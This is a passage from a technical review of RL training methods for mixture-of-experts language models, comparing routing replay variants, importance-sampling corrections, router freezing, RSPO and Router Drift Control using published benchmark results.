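The single-update result conflicts with that of Ma and colleagues, whose GRPO runs with R3 stayed stable without an engine correction and scored higher than those with TIS alone. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the earlier experiments were small, with at most 180 steps, and generated rollouts in bf16, which is a less demanding test than FP8.

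The difference in precision is the more convincing explanation. When both engines use bf16, replay removes nearly all of the extreme probability differences, so little may be left for an engine correction to fix. In FP8, rounding inside the experts adds errors that replay can't remove. The length of the runs probably explains less, because Zheng and colleagues report that training collapses rapidly without the correction.

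The two teams also compared R3 with different baselines. Zheng and colleagues' main runs already corrected for the engine gap, so they found that R3 adds nothing to a working correction when there is one update per batch. This agrees with Ma and colleagues' results, in which TIS combined with R3 scored slightly lower than R3 alone. But the two teams' results conflict on whether R3 can replace the correction, and no published experiment has changed only the rollout precision to settle this.

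### Choosing between R2 and R3

Two other groups provide evidence on the same question. Dong and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with GRPO and each form of replay, and averaged the scores over four math competitions. Jin and colleagues compared GRPO with and without R3 on Qwen3-30B-A3B, using 8-bit rollouts as the Qwen team did. The table gives the differences in percentage points, with those for Jin and colleagues averaged over AIME 2024 and AIME 2025:

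| Updates per batch | Better choice in Zheng and colleagues | R3 minus R2, Dong and colleagues | R3 minus no replay, Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No replay | | −1.3 |
| 2 | R2 | +4.6 | |
| 4 | R3 | +9.5 | +7.4 |
| 8 | R3 | +4.0 | |
| 16 | | | +8.2 |

The groups agree that R3 helps with four or more updates per batch, at least on math. On ZebraLogic's logic puzzles, Jin and colleagues found that R3 raised accuracy by 9 points with four updates but lowered it by 8 with sixteen.

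Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Jin and colleagues found a clear gain from replay with one update, so it is sensible to start with an engine correction without replay, especially with 8-bit rollouts. Adding R3 is reasonable if the run still becomes unstable, as it did when Ma and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned model with TIS alone.

The evidence is mixed on which form of replay works better with two updates per batch. Zheng and colleagues preferred R2, but R3 scored 4.6 points higher in Dong and colleagues' experiments. MiniRL's engine correction may explain the difference, because it already deals with part of the mismatch that R2 leaves. Dong and colleagues also averaged their R3 scores over three runs but reported no repeated runs for R2. A team that makes two updates per batch would do best to test both forms on its own model.

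The number of experts per token also matters. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* calls replay of the rollout routes the most important MoE-specific change for stable reinforcement learning. Its model selects only one expert per token in each layer, so a routing mismatch is more damaging. But a wrong replay is also more harmful, because the expert that native routing would have chosen gets no direct gradient from that token.

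Asynchronous training adds staleness that replay can't remove. In the high-lag setting of *Stale but Stable*, the rollout engine received new weights after every eight updates. Plain GRPO and plain GSPO both collapsed after more than 400 steps, while the paper marks no collapse in any run with R3. However, R3 alone didn't keep the probabilities close. At the end of training, the average mismatch was 0.022 for GRPO with R3 and 0.011 for plain GRPO. (The paper's text puts the R3 runs at around 0.007, which doesn't match these values.) Combining R3 with TIS reduced the mismatch to 0.008, so with data this stale, replay works better alongside a probability correction than in place of one.

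### Whether GSPO makes replay unnecessary

Five months before the MiniRL experiments, the Qwen team described replay as a workaround that its new method, GSPO, made obsolete. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng and colleagues wrote that GSPO "fundamentally resolves the expert-activation volatility issue" and cited replay's memory and communication overhead as a drawback. In December, however, the team called replay essential for stable training with several updates per batch.

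These statements are about different objectives. The July experiments compared GSPO without replay to GRPO with R2. The December experiments compared versions of MiniRL, which uses token ratios, and did not include GSPO. In a footnote, Zheng and colleagues mention clipping whole responses as an alternative but leave it for future work, because clipping tokens had worked well enough. The December results therefore show that a token-level method needs replay when data are stale, but leave open whether GSPO does.

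Later results cast doubt on the July claim. *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025), whose authors include several members of the Qwen team, reports that GSPO without replay and GRPO with R2 both collapsed early on a model fine-tuned from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. The paper's own method, which gradually reduces the weight of tokens with unusual ratios instead of clipping them, remained stable without replay.

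Dong and colleagues repeated the July comparison on the same base model and found that neither method was consistently better. GSPO scored 1.8 points lower than GRPO with R2 at two updates per batch, 3.3 points higher at four, and 0.6 points lower at eight. The comparison isn't entirely even, because only their GSPO runs included a small penalty for moving away from a reference model.

*ReSPO* (2026) tested replay more directly by adding R3 to its own sequence-level objective and changing nothing else, in two runs of 1,024 updates on Qwen3-30B-A3B. R3 barely changed the best score in the first 256 updates. Over the last 128, it raised the average score by 1.84 percentage points and reduced the score's standard deviation from 2.11 to 0.75 points. Part of the gain may come from shorter responses, because the score penalizes excessive length and R3 nearly eliminated responses that reached the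 length limit. *Stale but Stable* and Ma and colleagues also found small gains from adding R3 to GSPO.

Sequence ratios therefore reduce the need for replay but do not always remove it. A team that already uses GSPO has little reason to add replay to a stable run, but replay is worth trying when the data are very stale or scores become erratic late in training.

### Forecasting the routes

R2 and R3 both replay routes chosen by old weights, so the replayed experts become less appropriate with every update. Predictive Routing Replay (PR2), which Dong and colleagues published in June 2026, tries to forecast which experts the router will select after the coming updates, and replays those.

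PR2 adds a small predictor to each router. The predictor is a weight matrix $\mathbf{W}_p$ of the same size as the router's own matrix $\mathbf{W}_r$, and it starts at zero. At the stage where R2 would record the old policy's routes, PR2 adds the predictor's output to the old router logits:

$$\hat{\boldsymbol{\rho}} = \text{softmax}\big(\mathbf{x}_{\text{old}}\mathbf{W}_{r,\text{old}} + \mathbf{x}_{\text{old}}\mathbf{W}_p\big)$$

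It selects the $K$ experts with the highest values in $\hat{\boldsymbol{\rho}}$, saves this selection, and uses it to compute the old probabilities. During the updates, the model uses the saved experts with the current gating weights, as in ordinary replay, so both probabilities in the GRPO ratio still come from the same experts.

In the toy layer, the old logits are 1.001 for expert B and 0.999 for expert C. If the predictor has learned from earlier training that inputs like this one are moving toward C, it might lower B's logit by 0.002 and raise C's by the same amount. PR2 would then save A and C. If the update does move the router toward C, the replayed experts match the native ones, and C receives a gradient that it would not have received under R2.

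The predictor learns from the changes that actually occur. After the first update in each batch, PR2 compares its forecast $\hat{\boldsymbol{\rho}}$ with the distribution $\boldsymbol{\rho}$ that the current router gives, and trains the predictor to reduce the difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PR2}} = \sum_{l=1}^{L}\mathbb{E}_t\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\boldsymbol{\rho}_t^{(l)}\,\|\,\hat{\boldsymbol{\rho}}_t^{(l)}\big)\right]$$

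The current distribution is a fixed target, so this loss trains the predictor without pulling the router toward the forecast. PR2 skips the loss in the first mini-batch because the router hasn't changed yet. To keep up with the router, the predictor also needs a much higher learning rate than the model, 1,000 to 10,000 times higher in the main Qwen3 experiments.

Dong and colleagues prove that a good enough forecast selects exactly the right experts. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the probabilities that the current router gives to the lowest-ranked selected expert and the highest-ranked excluded one. The forecast selects the same set whenever

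$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\boldsymbol{\rho}\,\|\,\hat{\boldsymbol{\rho}}\big) < \frac{\Delta^2}{2}$$

The guarantee is weakest for near-ties, where routes tend to change. For a gap of 0.001, it holds only if the KL is below $5 \times 10^{-7}$.

The main experiments used GRPO on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, with responses of up to 16,000 tokens. A variant called PR3 makes the forecast in the rollout engine, so the model also generates its responses with the predicted experts. PR3 is to R3 what PR2 is to R2. The table gives the average accuracy in percent on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and HMMT 2025:

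| Updates per batch | No replay | R2 | PR2 | R3 | PR3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34.74 | 37.55 | 46.80 | 42.14 | 44.70 |
| 4 | 30.60 | 33.24 | 46.24 | 42.73 | 46.03 |
| 8 | 30.31 | 33.74 | 41.90 | 37.75 | 40.00 |

PR2 scored 8 to 13 points higher than R2, while PR3 scored only 2 to 3 points higher than R3. The smaller gain is the more reliable estimate of forecasting's benefit because the R3 and PR3 results are averages over three runs. With two updates per batch, PR2's training curves were also smoother. GRPO without replay had loss spikes and abrupt drops in reward, and R2 still had late swings in clipping and entropy.

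Dong and colleagues found smaller gains on other models, which they trained on grade-school math with responses of up to 1,000 tokens. PR2 beat R2 by 1.2 to 3.4 points on Moonlight-16B-A3B and by less than a point on OLMoE-1B-7B. These tests may understate the benefit for long reasoning because the responses were so short.

PR2's predictors add little computation. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, they have about 12.6 million weights, as many as the routers, and add 0.69% to the expert computation when PR2 records routes. Memory is a larger concern because training the predictors requires the old router inputs and logits. These take up about 453 MB per response, even though PR2 keeps them for only about 2,000 tokens, while the routes take up 25 MB for a response of maximum length.

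It is unclear why PR2 improved so much on R2. With two updates per batch, the replayed experts fully matched the current router's choice in 91.5% of routers under PR2, compared with 88.8% under R2. That difference of 2.7 percentage points seems small for a 9-point gain in accuracy. The additional matches may involve unusually important tokens, or small errors may compound over many updates. The predictor might also help for reasons unrelated to forecast accuracy, such as exposing more experts to gradients. Replacing the forecasts with equally frequent random route changes would test this last explanation.

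## Keeping native routing and reweighting or dropping drifted data

Routing replay stabilizes the probability ratios by fixing a token's experts in advance. Other remedies let the current router choose the experts and change how much each token or response counts in the update. Freezing the router falls between these approaches, because the router still chooses the experts but its weights are no longer updated.

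### Freezing the router

Routes can still change when the routers are frozen, because the routers' inputs keep changing. One of Ma and colleagues' collapsed runs had frozen routers.

Zhang and colleagues tested freezing the router on their 385-million-parameter model, which they had pretrained on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. They also tested two forms of replay. One copied the old policy's router logits, so the router received no gradient, and the other reused only the old policy's choice of experts. None of the three methods made training satisfactorily stable. Zhang and colleagues argue that freezing assumes the initial router already suits the new objective, and that it limits the model's ability to adapt.

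Xiaomi's developers had better results with a frozen router in *MiMo-V2.6*. The busiest expert in the monitored layer stayed at about 5.5 times the average load, the share of nearly idle experts stayed near 1%, and benchmark scores rose normally. In the comparison run with trainable routers, tokens crowded onto a few experts.

Zhang and colleagues measured reward in a tiny model whose router had learned from a single puzzle, while Xiaomi measured expert load in a huge model whose router probably needed less adjustment. Xiaomi also replayed routes and dropped tokens with extreme ratios, so its stable run can't be attributed to freezing alone. Its report covers only 20 steps with trainable routers, too few to show whether freezing lowers the final score.

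### Capping and masking token weights

In August 2025, Yao, Liu and colleagues proposed truncated importance sampling (TIS) to correct for engine mismatch, after finding tokens that the inference engine gave a probability of 1 and the training engine gave a probability of 0. They demonstrated it on Qwen2.5-32B, a dense model, so it was not designed for routing problems and needs no record of the routes.

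A month later, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), a team at Ant Group unconnected with the GMPO paper, argued that such a correction may reach a plateau on MoE models. They measured larger engine differences in MoE models than in a dense one, and found that the differences spread more widely at later positions in a response. Their method, IcePop, drops tokens with extreme ratios instead of capping them. With $v_t$ for the training engine's probability divided by the rollout engine's under the old weights, the two weights are

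$$w^{\text{TIS}}_t = \min(v_t, C), \qquad w^{\text{IcePop}}_t = \begin{cases} v_t & \alpha \le v_t \le \beta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Each weight multiplies the token's usual clipped GRPO term. Suppose TIS has a cap of 2 and IcePop has bounds of 0.5 and 5:

| Rollout probability | Training probability | $v_t$ | TIS weight | IcePop weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
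| 0.22 | 0.45 | 2.06 | 2.00 | 2.06 |
| 0.01 | 0.17 | 17 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |

The first two rows show the expert swap from the earlier toy layer, which both methods treat almost identically. They differ mainly on the third token, which TIS keeps at double weight and IcePop removes. The fourth token's weight of 0.06 is already close to zero, so the methods differ little there.

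Yu and colleagues compared these corrections on three MoE models, with three training runs per method. They trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and averaged accuracy over five math benchmarks. The table gives the mean and standard deviation in percent. CIS (calibrated importance sampling) is their own method.

| Model | No correction | Uncapped ratio | TIS | IcePop | GSPO | CIS |
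|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat | 31.0 ± 0.2 | 32.5 ± 1.2 | 31.4 ± 2.5 | 34.2 ± 0.6 | 28.9 ± 1.3 | 34.8 ± 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 35.8 ± 1.1 | 35.5 ± 0.3 | 36.0 ± 0.5 | 36.7 ± 0.7 | 36.5 ± 0.4 | 37.2 ± 0.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 68.3 ± 0.3 | 68.7 ± 0.3 | 69.1 ± 0.3 | 69.0 ± 0.5 | 69.2 ± 0.2 | 69.9 ± 0.6 |

IcePop clearly beat TIS only on the smallest model. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, all the corrections scored within about a point of each other, and the untrained model already scored 67.8, so the test left little room for any method to stand out. The comparison also omits replay, and grade-school problems don't require the very long responses in which mismatch is most harmful.

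CIS replaces the fixed cap with one that depends on the training probability $p$:

$$w^{\text{CIS}}_t = \min\big(v_t,\ 1 + \lambda(1-p)\big)$$

With $\lambda = 2.3$, the cap is 3.07 for a token with probability 0.10 and 1.23 for one with probability 0.90. The cap varies because the same gap in log-odds changes the ratio much more for low-probability tokens, so a fixed cap would mostly affect those.

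A badly placed cap on the weights can be worse than no cap. Yu and colleagues lowered the TIS cap from 2 to 1.13 on the smallest model, which affected 4.3% of tokens, only slightly more than the 3.8% affected by CIS. Yet average accuracy fell to 8.9%, compared with 28.9% for the untrained model. A version of CIS that also raised small weights to a minimum was just as harmful, scoring 6.0%. Ratios above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance in their measurements, so a lower limit has almost no variance to remove.

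In May 2026, IcePop's developers reported a related weakness (Guo, Sun and colleagues, 2026). As training went on, IcePop masked fewer tokens even though the gap between the engines widened. Narrowing the accepted range of probability ratios to between 0.4 and 5 made the gap grow dramatically. They also found that IcePop removes too many low-probability tokens. With an upper bound of 5, it would drop a token whose probability goes from 0.01 in the rollout engine to 0.06 in the training engine, a ratio of 6, but keep one that goes from 0.99 to 0.60, a ratio of 0.61.

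Their replacement, KPop, treats the vocabulary as two outcomes, the given token and all other tokens, and masks the token if the KL between the engines' distributions over those outcomes is too large. This KL is 0.03 or 0.06 for the first token in the example, depending on the direction, and 0.46 or 1.18 for the second, so KPop would mask the second token before the first. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, KPop scored 33.5, 36.2 and 69.1 on the three models, no improvement over IcePop beyond the noise.

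In *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi bases its mask on the full ratio between the rollout engine's probability and the current policy's. It starts with bounds of 0.2 and 5 and keeps separate bounds for positive and negative advantages. When the policy's entropy falls too low, Xiaomi widens the positive bounds and narrows the negative ones, and it does the opposite when entropy rises too high.

*Online ice pop* (Hu, 2025) argues that IcePop combined with fresh data makes replay unnecessary. With one update per batch, drift can't enter the ratio, so the mask only has to handle the engine mismatch. Zheng and colleagues offer some support, since their single-update runs were stable without replay when they capped the weights at 5. But Ma and colleagues' instruction-tuned model collapsed at step 105 with one update per batch and a TIS cap of 2. A mask might have prevented the collapse, though nobody has published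 that test.

### What token probabilities can't detect

TIS and IcePop adjust for a route change only if it changes the token's probability, so they miss the equal-output case of Jin and colleagues, in which experts B and C of the toy layer both output 2. If the training engine replaces B with C, $v_t$ stays at 1 and the token keeps its full weight, but its gradient trains C instead of B. The two experts may give different outputs on other inputs, so the update changes the model's later behaviour in a way the ratio does not reflect.

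Exactly equal outputs must be rare in practice. Many more route changes go undetected because the token is nearly certain, so its ratio hardly moves. These changes probably do less harm, though, because the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its log-odds is $1-p$. A token with a probability of 0.99 therefore affects the weights about 90 times less than one with a probability of 0.10.

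A hidden change also may not be an error. The policy gradient is the gradient of the current policy's probabilities, and the current policy uses expert C for this token, so C is the right expert to train. Route differences are useful as a warning only if they predict problems that probabilities don't, which has to be tested. Two methods make such a test possible, one by giving shifted data less weight and the other by removing it.

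### Router-Shift Policy Optimization

Zhang and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and Peking University, developed Router-Shift Policy Optimization (RSPO) as an alternative to freezing and replay. For each token, it looks up the $K$ experts that the old policy selected in each of the $L$ layers and measures how much the router's scores for them have changed. Let $r_{\text{old}}^{(l,k)}$ be the old score of the $k$-th selected expert in layer $l$, and $r^{(l,k)}$ its current score. The shift weight is

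$$\gamma_t = \max\left(\gamma_{\min},\ \exp\left(-\frac{1}{LK}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\log r^{(l,k)} - \log r_{\text{old}}^{(l,k)}\right|\right)\right)$$

The weight $\gamma_t$ is 1 if no scores have changed and 0.91 if every score has risen by 10%. The floor $\gamma_{\min}$ stops the weight from approaching zero, so a token with a large shift still contributes to the update. RSPO computes both sets of scores in the training engine, before and after updates, so it addresses routing drift but not mismatch with the rollout engine.

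The formula averages over all layers and selected experts, so isolated changes barely affect it. In a model with 48 layers and eight experts per token, halving one expert's score gives a weight of 0.998. Swaps between nearly tied experts also have little effect. In the toy layer, B's logit changes by only 0.002 when C replaces it, so $\gamma_t$ is 0.999 even though the token's probability ratio drops to 0.70. RSPO therefore down-weights tokens whose routing scores have shifted broadly, and relies on clipping to handle sudden swaps at the cutoff.

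#### How the weight enters the objective

RSPO clips each token ratio, multiplies the result by $\gamma_t$, and then takes a geometric mean over the response as GMPO does. Because of this mean, the weight doesn't single out the tokens that shifted. For a correct response, leaving constants aside, the gradient is

$$\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\bar{w}_t\,\gamma_t\right)^{1/T}\hat{A}\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t \in U}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t \mid c_t)$$

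where $\bar{w}_t$ is the clipped ratio and $U$ is the set of unclipped tokens. Every token in the sum has the same multiplier. If one token out of 1,000 has a shift weight of 0.5 and the rest have 1, the multiplier for the whole response falls by less than 0.1%. The weight matters only when routing has shifted across much of a response. Combined with GRPO's separate token ratios, which Zhang and colleagues also tried, it does act on single tokens.

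RSPO's published formula and sample code appear to differ in two ways that matter for implementation. In the formula, the sign of the advantage is an exponent that also covers $\gamma_t$, so a wrong response has its ratio divided by the shift weight. Greater drift would then strengthen the push against wrong responses, although the stated aim is to give drifted tokens less influence. The code appears to multiply by the weight for either sign. The code also averages after taking the exponential, while the formula averages before. If nine of ten scores stayed the same and the tenth changed by a factor of 20, the formula would give a weight of 0.74 and the code 0.91.

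RSPO treats $\gamma_t$ as a constant when it computes gradients. When Zhang and colleagues let gradients flow through it on their small model, reward collapsed after about 40 steps. They suggest that this ties the routing penalty to the clipped sequence objective and amplifies the variance. The sign of the advantage may also matter. With $\gamma_t$ as a multiplier, training would raise it for correct responses, pulling the router back toward its old scores, but lower it for wrong responses, pushing the router further from them.

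#### Results and ablations

The main experiment trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on about 40,000 math problems, with responses of up to 8,000 tokens and two updates per batch. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | GSPO | GMPO | RSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 80.4 | 77.0 | 80.4 | 80.1 | 80.1 |
| AMC 2023 | 90.0 | 82.5 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 95.0 |
| MATH500 | 90.7 | 91.8 | 93.6 | 94.2 | 94.2 |
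| Minerva | 47.7 | 48.2 | 48.9 | 49.3 | 50.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 62.0 | 58.1 | 64.0 | 65.9 | 65.8 |
| Average | 74.2 | 71.5 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 77.1 |

GMPO is the most informative baseline because RSPO without the shift weight is essentially GMPO. RSPO leads GMPO by 0.7 points, and the lead comes from two benchmarks. All the AMC scores are multiples of 2.5, which fits a set of 40 problems (the paper says 83), so RSPO's advantage there is one problem, which accounts for 0.5 points of the lead. RSPO also solves four more of Minerva's 272 problems. Except on AIME, the model gave one answer per problem, and the paper reports a single result per method, so the shift weight has no demonstrated effect on final accuracy. RSPO's 5.6-point lead over GRPO is much larger, but GSPO and GMPO achieve nearly all of that gain without using router information.

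These are the figures from the preprint of October 2025. The paper later appeared at ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference.

Floors of 0.5 and 0.8 gave similar training curves, while a floor of 0.2 suppressed too much of the signal and slowed learning. At a floor of 0.8, the shift weight can change a correct response's multiplier by at most 20%, so most of the range the formula allows seems unnecessary.

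The stronger evidence for RSPO concerns stability. On the small Countdown model, adding the shift weight smoothed GSPO's training and made GRPO less likely to diverge. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, RSPO had the highest and steadiest validation curve, and the share of tokens whose routes stayed the same after an update rose throughout training. Zhang and colleagues credit the reweighting for that rise, but the share could also rise because the policy changes less as it converges. They also read RSPO's higher token entropy as a sign of more varied use of experts, although token entropy measures uncertainty about the next token, not the route.

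### Router Drift Control

RSPO keeps every response and adjusts its weight. Router Drift Control (RDC), which Jin and colleagues published in 2026, instead removes the responses whose routing changed most and trains on the rest with native routing. RDC compares the rollout engine's routes with the training engine's, so its drift score combines mismatch and drift.

For a response of $T$ tokens, RDC first calculates how often each engine used each expert. If $E_{t,l}$ is the set of $K$ experts selected for token $t$ in layer $l$, the share of selections that went to expert $e$ is

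$$u_l(e) = \frac{1}{TK}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\left[e \in E_{t,l}\right]$$

The shares in a layer add up to 1. Next, it measures the distance between the rollout engine's shares $u_l^{\mu}$ and the training engine's shares $u_l^{\pi}$ by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, and averages over the layers:

$$D(y) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{2}\sum_{e}\left|u_l^{\mu}(e) - u_l^{\pi}(e)\right|$$

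The score is 0 if both engines used every expert equally often and 1 if they had no experts in common.

#### Route changes that cancel

Because the score compares totals, it can miss route changes entirely. Take a response of two tokens in a layer that selects one expert per token:

| Case | Rollout: token 1, token 2 | Training: token 1, token 2 | Tokens rerouted | Drift score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
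| One token changes | A, B | B, B | 1 of 2 | 0.5 |
| The tokens exchange experts | A, B | B, A | 2 of 2 | 0 |

In the second case every route has changed, but each engine used A once and B once. The drift score is at most the share of expert selections that differ, and can be far lower. It detects a consistent movement of tokens from some experts to others.

The cancellation also makes the score depend on length. Suppose a layer selects eight of 128 equally used experts for each token, and 1.25% of those selections change at random. The expected score is then about 0.007 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.0025 for one of 10,000, because random changes have more chances to offset each other in the longer response. Dropping the highest-scoring responses across the whole batch would therefore mostly remove short ones.

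Jin and colleagues therefore rank responses only against others of similar length. They divide each mini-batch into five length groups, with boundaries at 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 12,288 tokens, and remove the top 8% of each group, rounded up to a whole response. Rounding up can remove a much larger share of a small group. A group of 60 responses loses five, or 8.3%, while a group of three loses one, and a response that is alone in its group is always removed.

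RDC needs the rollout engine to report its routes, as R3 does, but it could work with much less data. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a table of expert counts has 48 × 128 entries per response, or about 25 kilobytes in 32-bit numbers, compared with 46 megabytes for the full routes of 30,000 tokens. The rollout engine would have to do the counting and exclude the prompt. RDC also adds some work on the training side, because the software needs the current routes of the whole mini-batch before it can select which responses to drop.

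#### Results by staleness

Jin and colleagues always combined RDC with TIS, using a cap of 2, so TIS alone is the baseline that isolates the filter. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on math problems with 8-bit rollouts and reported the best accuracy that each run reached, in percent:

| Setting | Method | ZebraLogic | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 update per batch | GRPO | 61.2 | 77.7 | 65.2 | 96.6 |
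| | R3 | 63.0 | 74.9 | 65.4 | 97.6 |
| | TIS | 66.1 | 80.0 | 71.3 | 98.2 |
| | TIS + RDC | 73.9 | 78.5 | 72.4 | 97.8 |
| 4 updates per batch | GRPO | 46.3 | 62.2 | 50.8 | 96.0 |
| | R3 | 55.2 | 69.9 | 57.9 | 96.6 |
| | TIS | 61.3 | 70.6 | 60.3 | 97.0 |
| | TIS + RDC | 68.1 | 71.5 | 62.5 | 97.6 |
| 16 updates per batch | GRPO | 61.1 | 53.4 | 40.0 | 92.2 |
| | R3 | 53.1 | 61.0 | 48.7 | 95.0 |
| | TIS | 78.2 | 70.6 | 62.9 | 97.6 |
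| | TIS + RDC | 86.1 | 77.0 | 67.2 | 97.8 |
| Asynchronous | GRPO | 46.9 | 63.4 | 50.7 | 96.2 |
| | R3 | 53.9 | 68.7 | 53.1 | 96.2 |
| | TIS | 53.7 | 65.0 | 54.8 | 96.4 |
| | TIS + RDC | 53.0 | 71.2 | 59.6 | 97.2 |

TIS accounts for most of the improvement over GRPO in the synchronous runs. With 16 updates per batch, it raised the average of the two AIME scores by 20 points, and RDC added another 5.4 points. Filtering scored lower than TIS alone in three cases: AIME 2024 and MATH500 with one update per batch, and ZebraLogic in asynchronous training, where R3 scored highest.

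On the AIME problems, the filter's benefit grows with staleness, as Jin and colleagues expected. Its average effect relative to TIS is −0.2 points with one update per batch, +1.6 with four, +5.4 with sixteen and +5.5 in asynchronous training. On the ZebraLogic puzzles, the gain is 7 to 8 points at all three synchronous settings and disappears in asynchronous training. If removing drifted responses were the whole explanation, the gain on these puzzles should also have been smallest with one update per batch, when the data is freshest.

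The larger AIME gains exceed the error from sampling answers. Each score is based on 960 answers (32 to each of 30 problems), which gives a standard error of at most 1.6 points. This excludes variation between training runs, and choosing each run's best checkpoint adds an upward bias. The gain with four updates is therefore too small to rely on, and even the gains above 5 points need to be replicated. The asynchronous training curves are somewhat reassuring, because RDC kept its accuracy late in the run while R3's declined and GRPO's reward collapsed.

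R3 is at a disadvantage in this comparison because Jin and colleagues ran it without TIS, and replay alone can't remove the rounding errors from 8-bit rollouts. Comparing RDC with TIS against R3 with TIS would be fairer.

#### What the filter removes

Removing 8% of the responses by any criterion other than chance changes what the model learns from. Length groups prevent the most obvious bias, but some remains inside each group. Under the random changes described above, a response of 4,100 tokens would score about 40% higher than one of 8,100, so the filter would tend to remove the shorter one. The rounding rule makes unusually short or long responses more likely to be removed. The data therefore don't necessarily shift toward shorter responses and may even shift toward longer ones.

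The filter's effect on the difficulty of the training data is harder to predict. Ma and colleagues found that engine disagreements concentrate in digits and mathematical symbols, so responses with many calculations may have higher drift scores than those that reason mostly in words. If harder problems need more calculation, the filter would make the training data easier. Jin and colleagues don't report how often the removed responses were correct or which prompts they came from.

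Filtering can also unbalance the advantages within a group of responses. In the earlier example with two correct responses out of eight, the advantages add up to zero. If the filter removes one correct response and the system doesn't recalculate the advantages, the rest add up to −1.73, and the update from that prompt mainly makes the wrong responses less likely. If filtering removed correct and wrong responses at different rates, this imbalance would persist over the whole run.

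Jin and colleagues didn't run a control that removes responses at random. Removing the same number at random from each length group would show whether the choice of responses matters or whether the gains come from chance or slightly smaller batches. A second control could remove the responses with the largest gap in token probabilities, as Trust Region Masking does with the largest token-level KL. If that worked equally well, recording the routes would add nothing, and a team could filter using probabilities its training software already computes.
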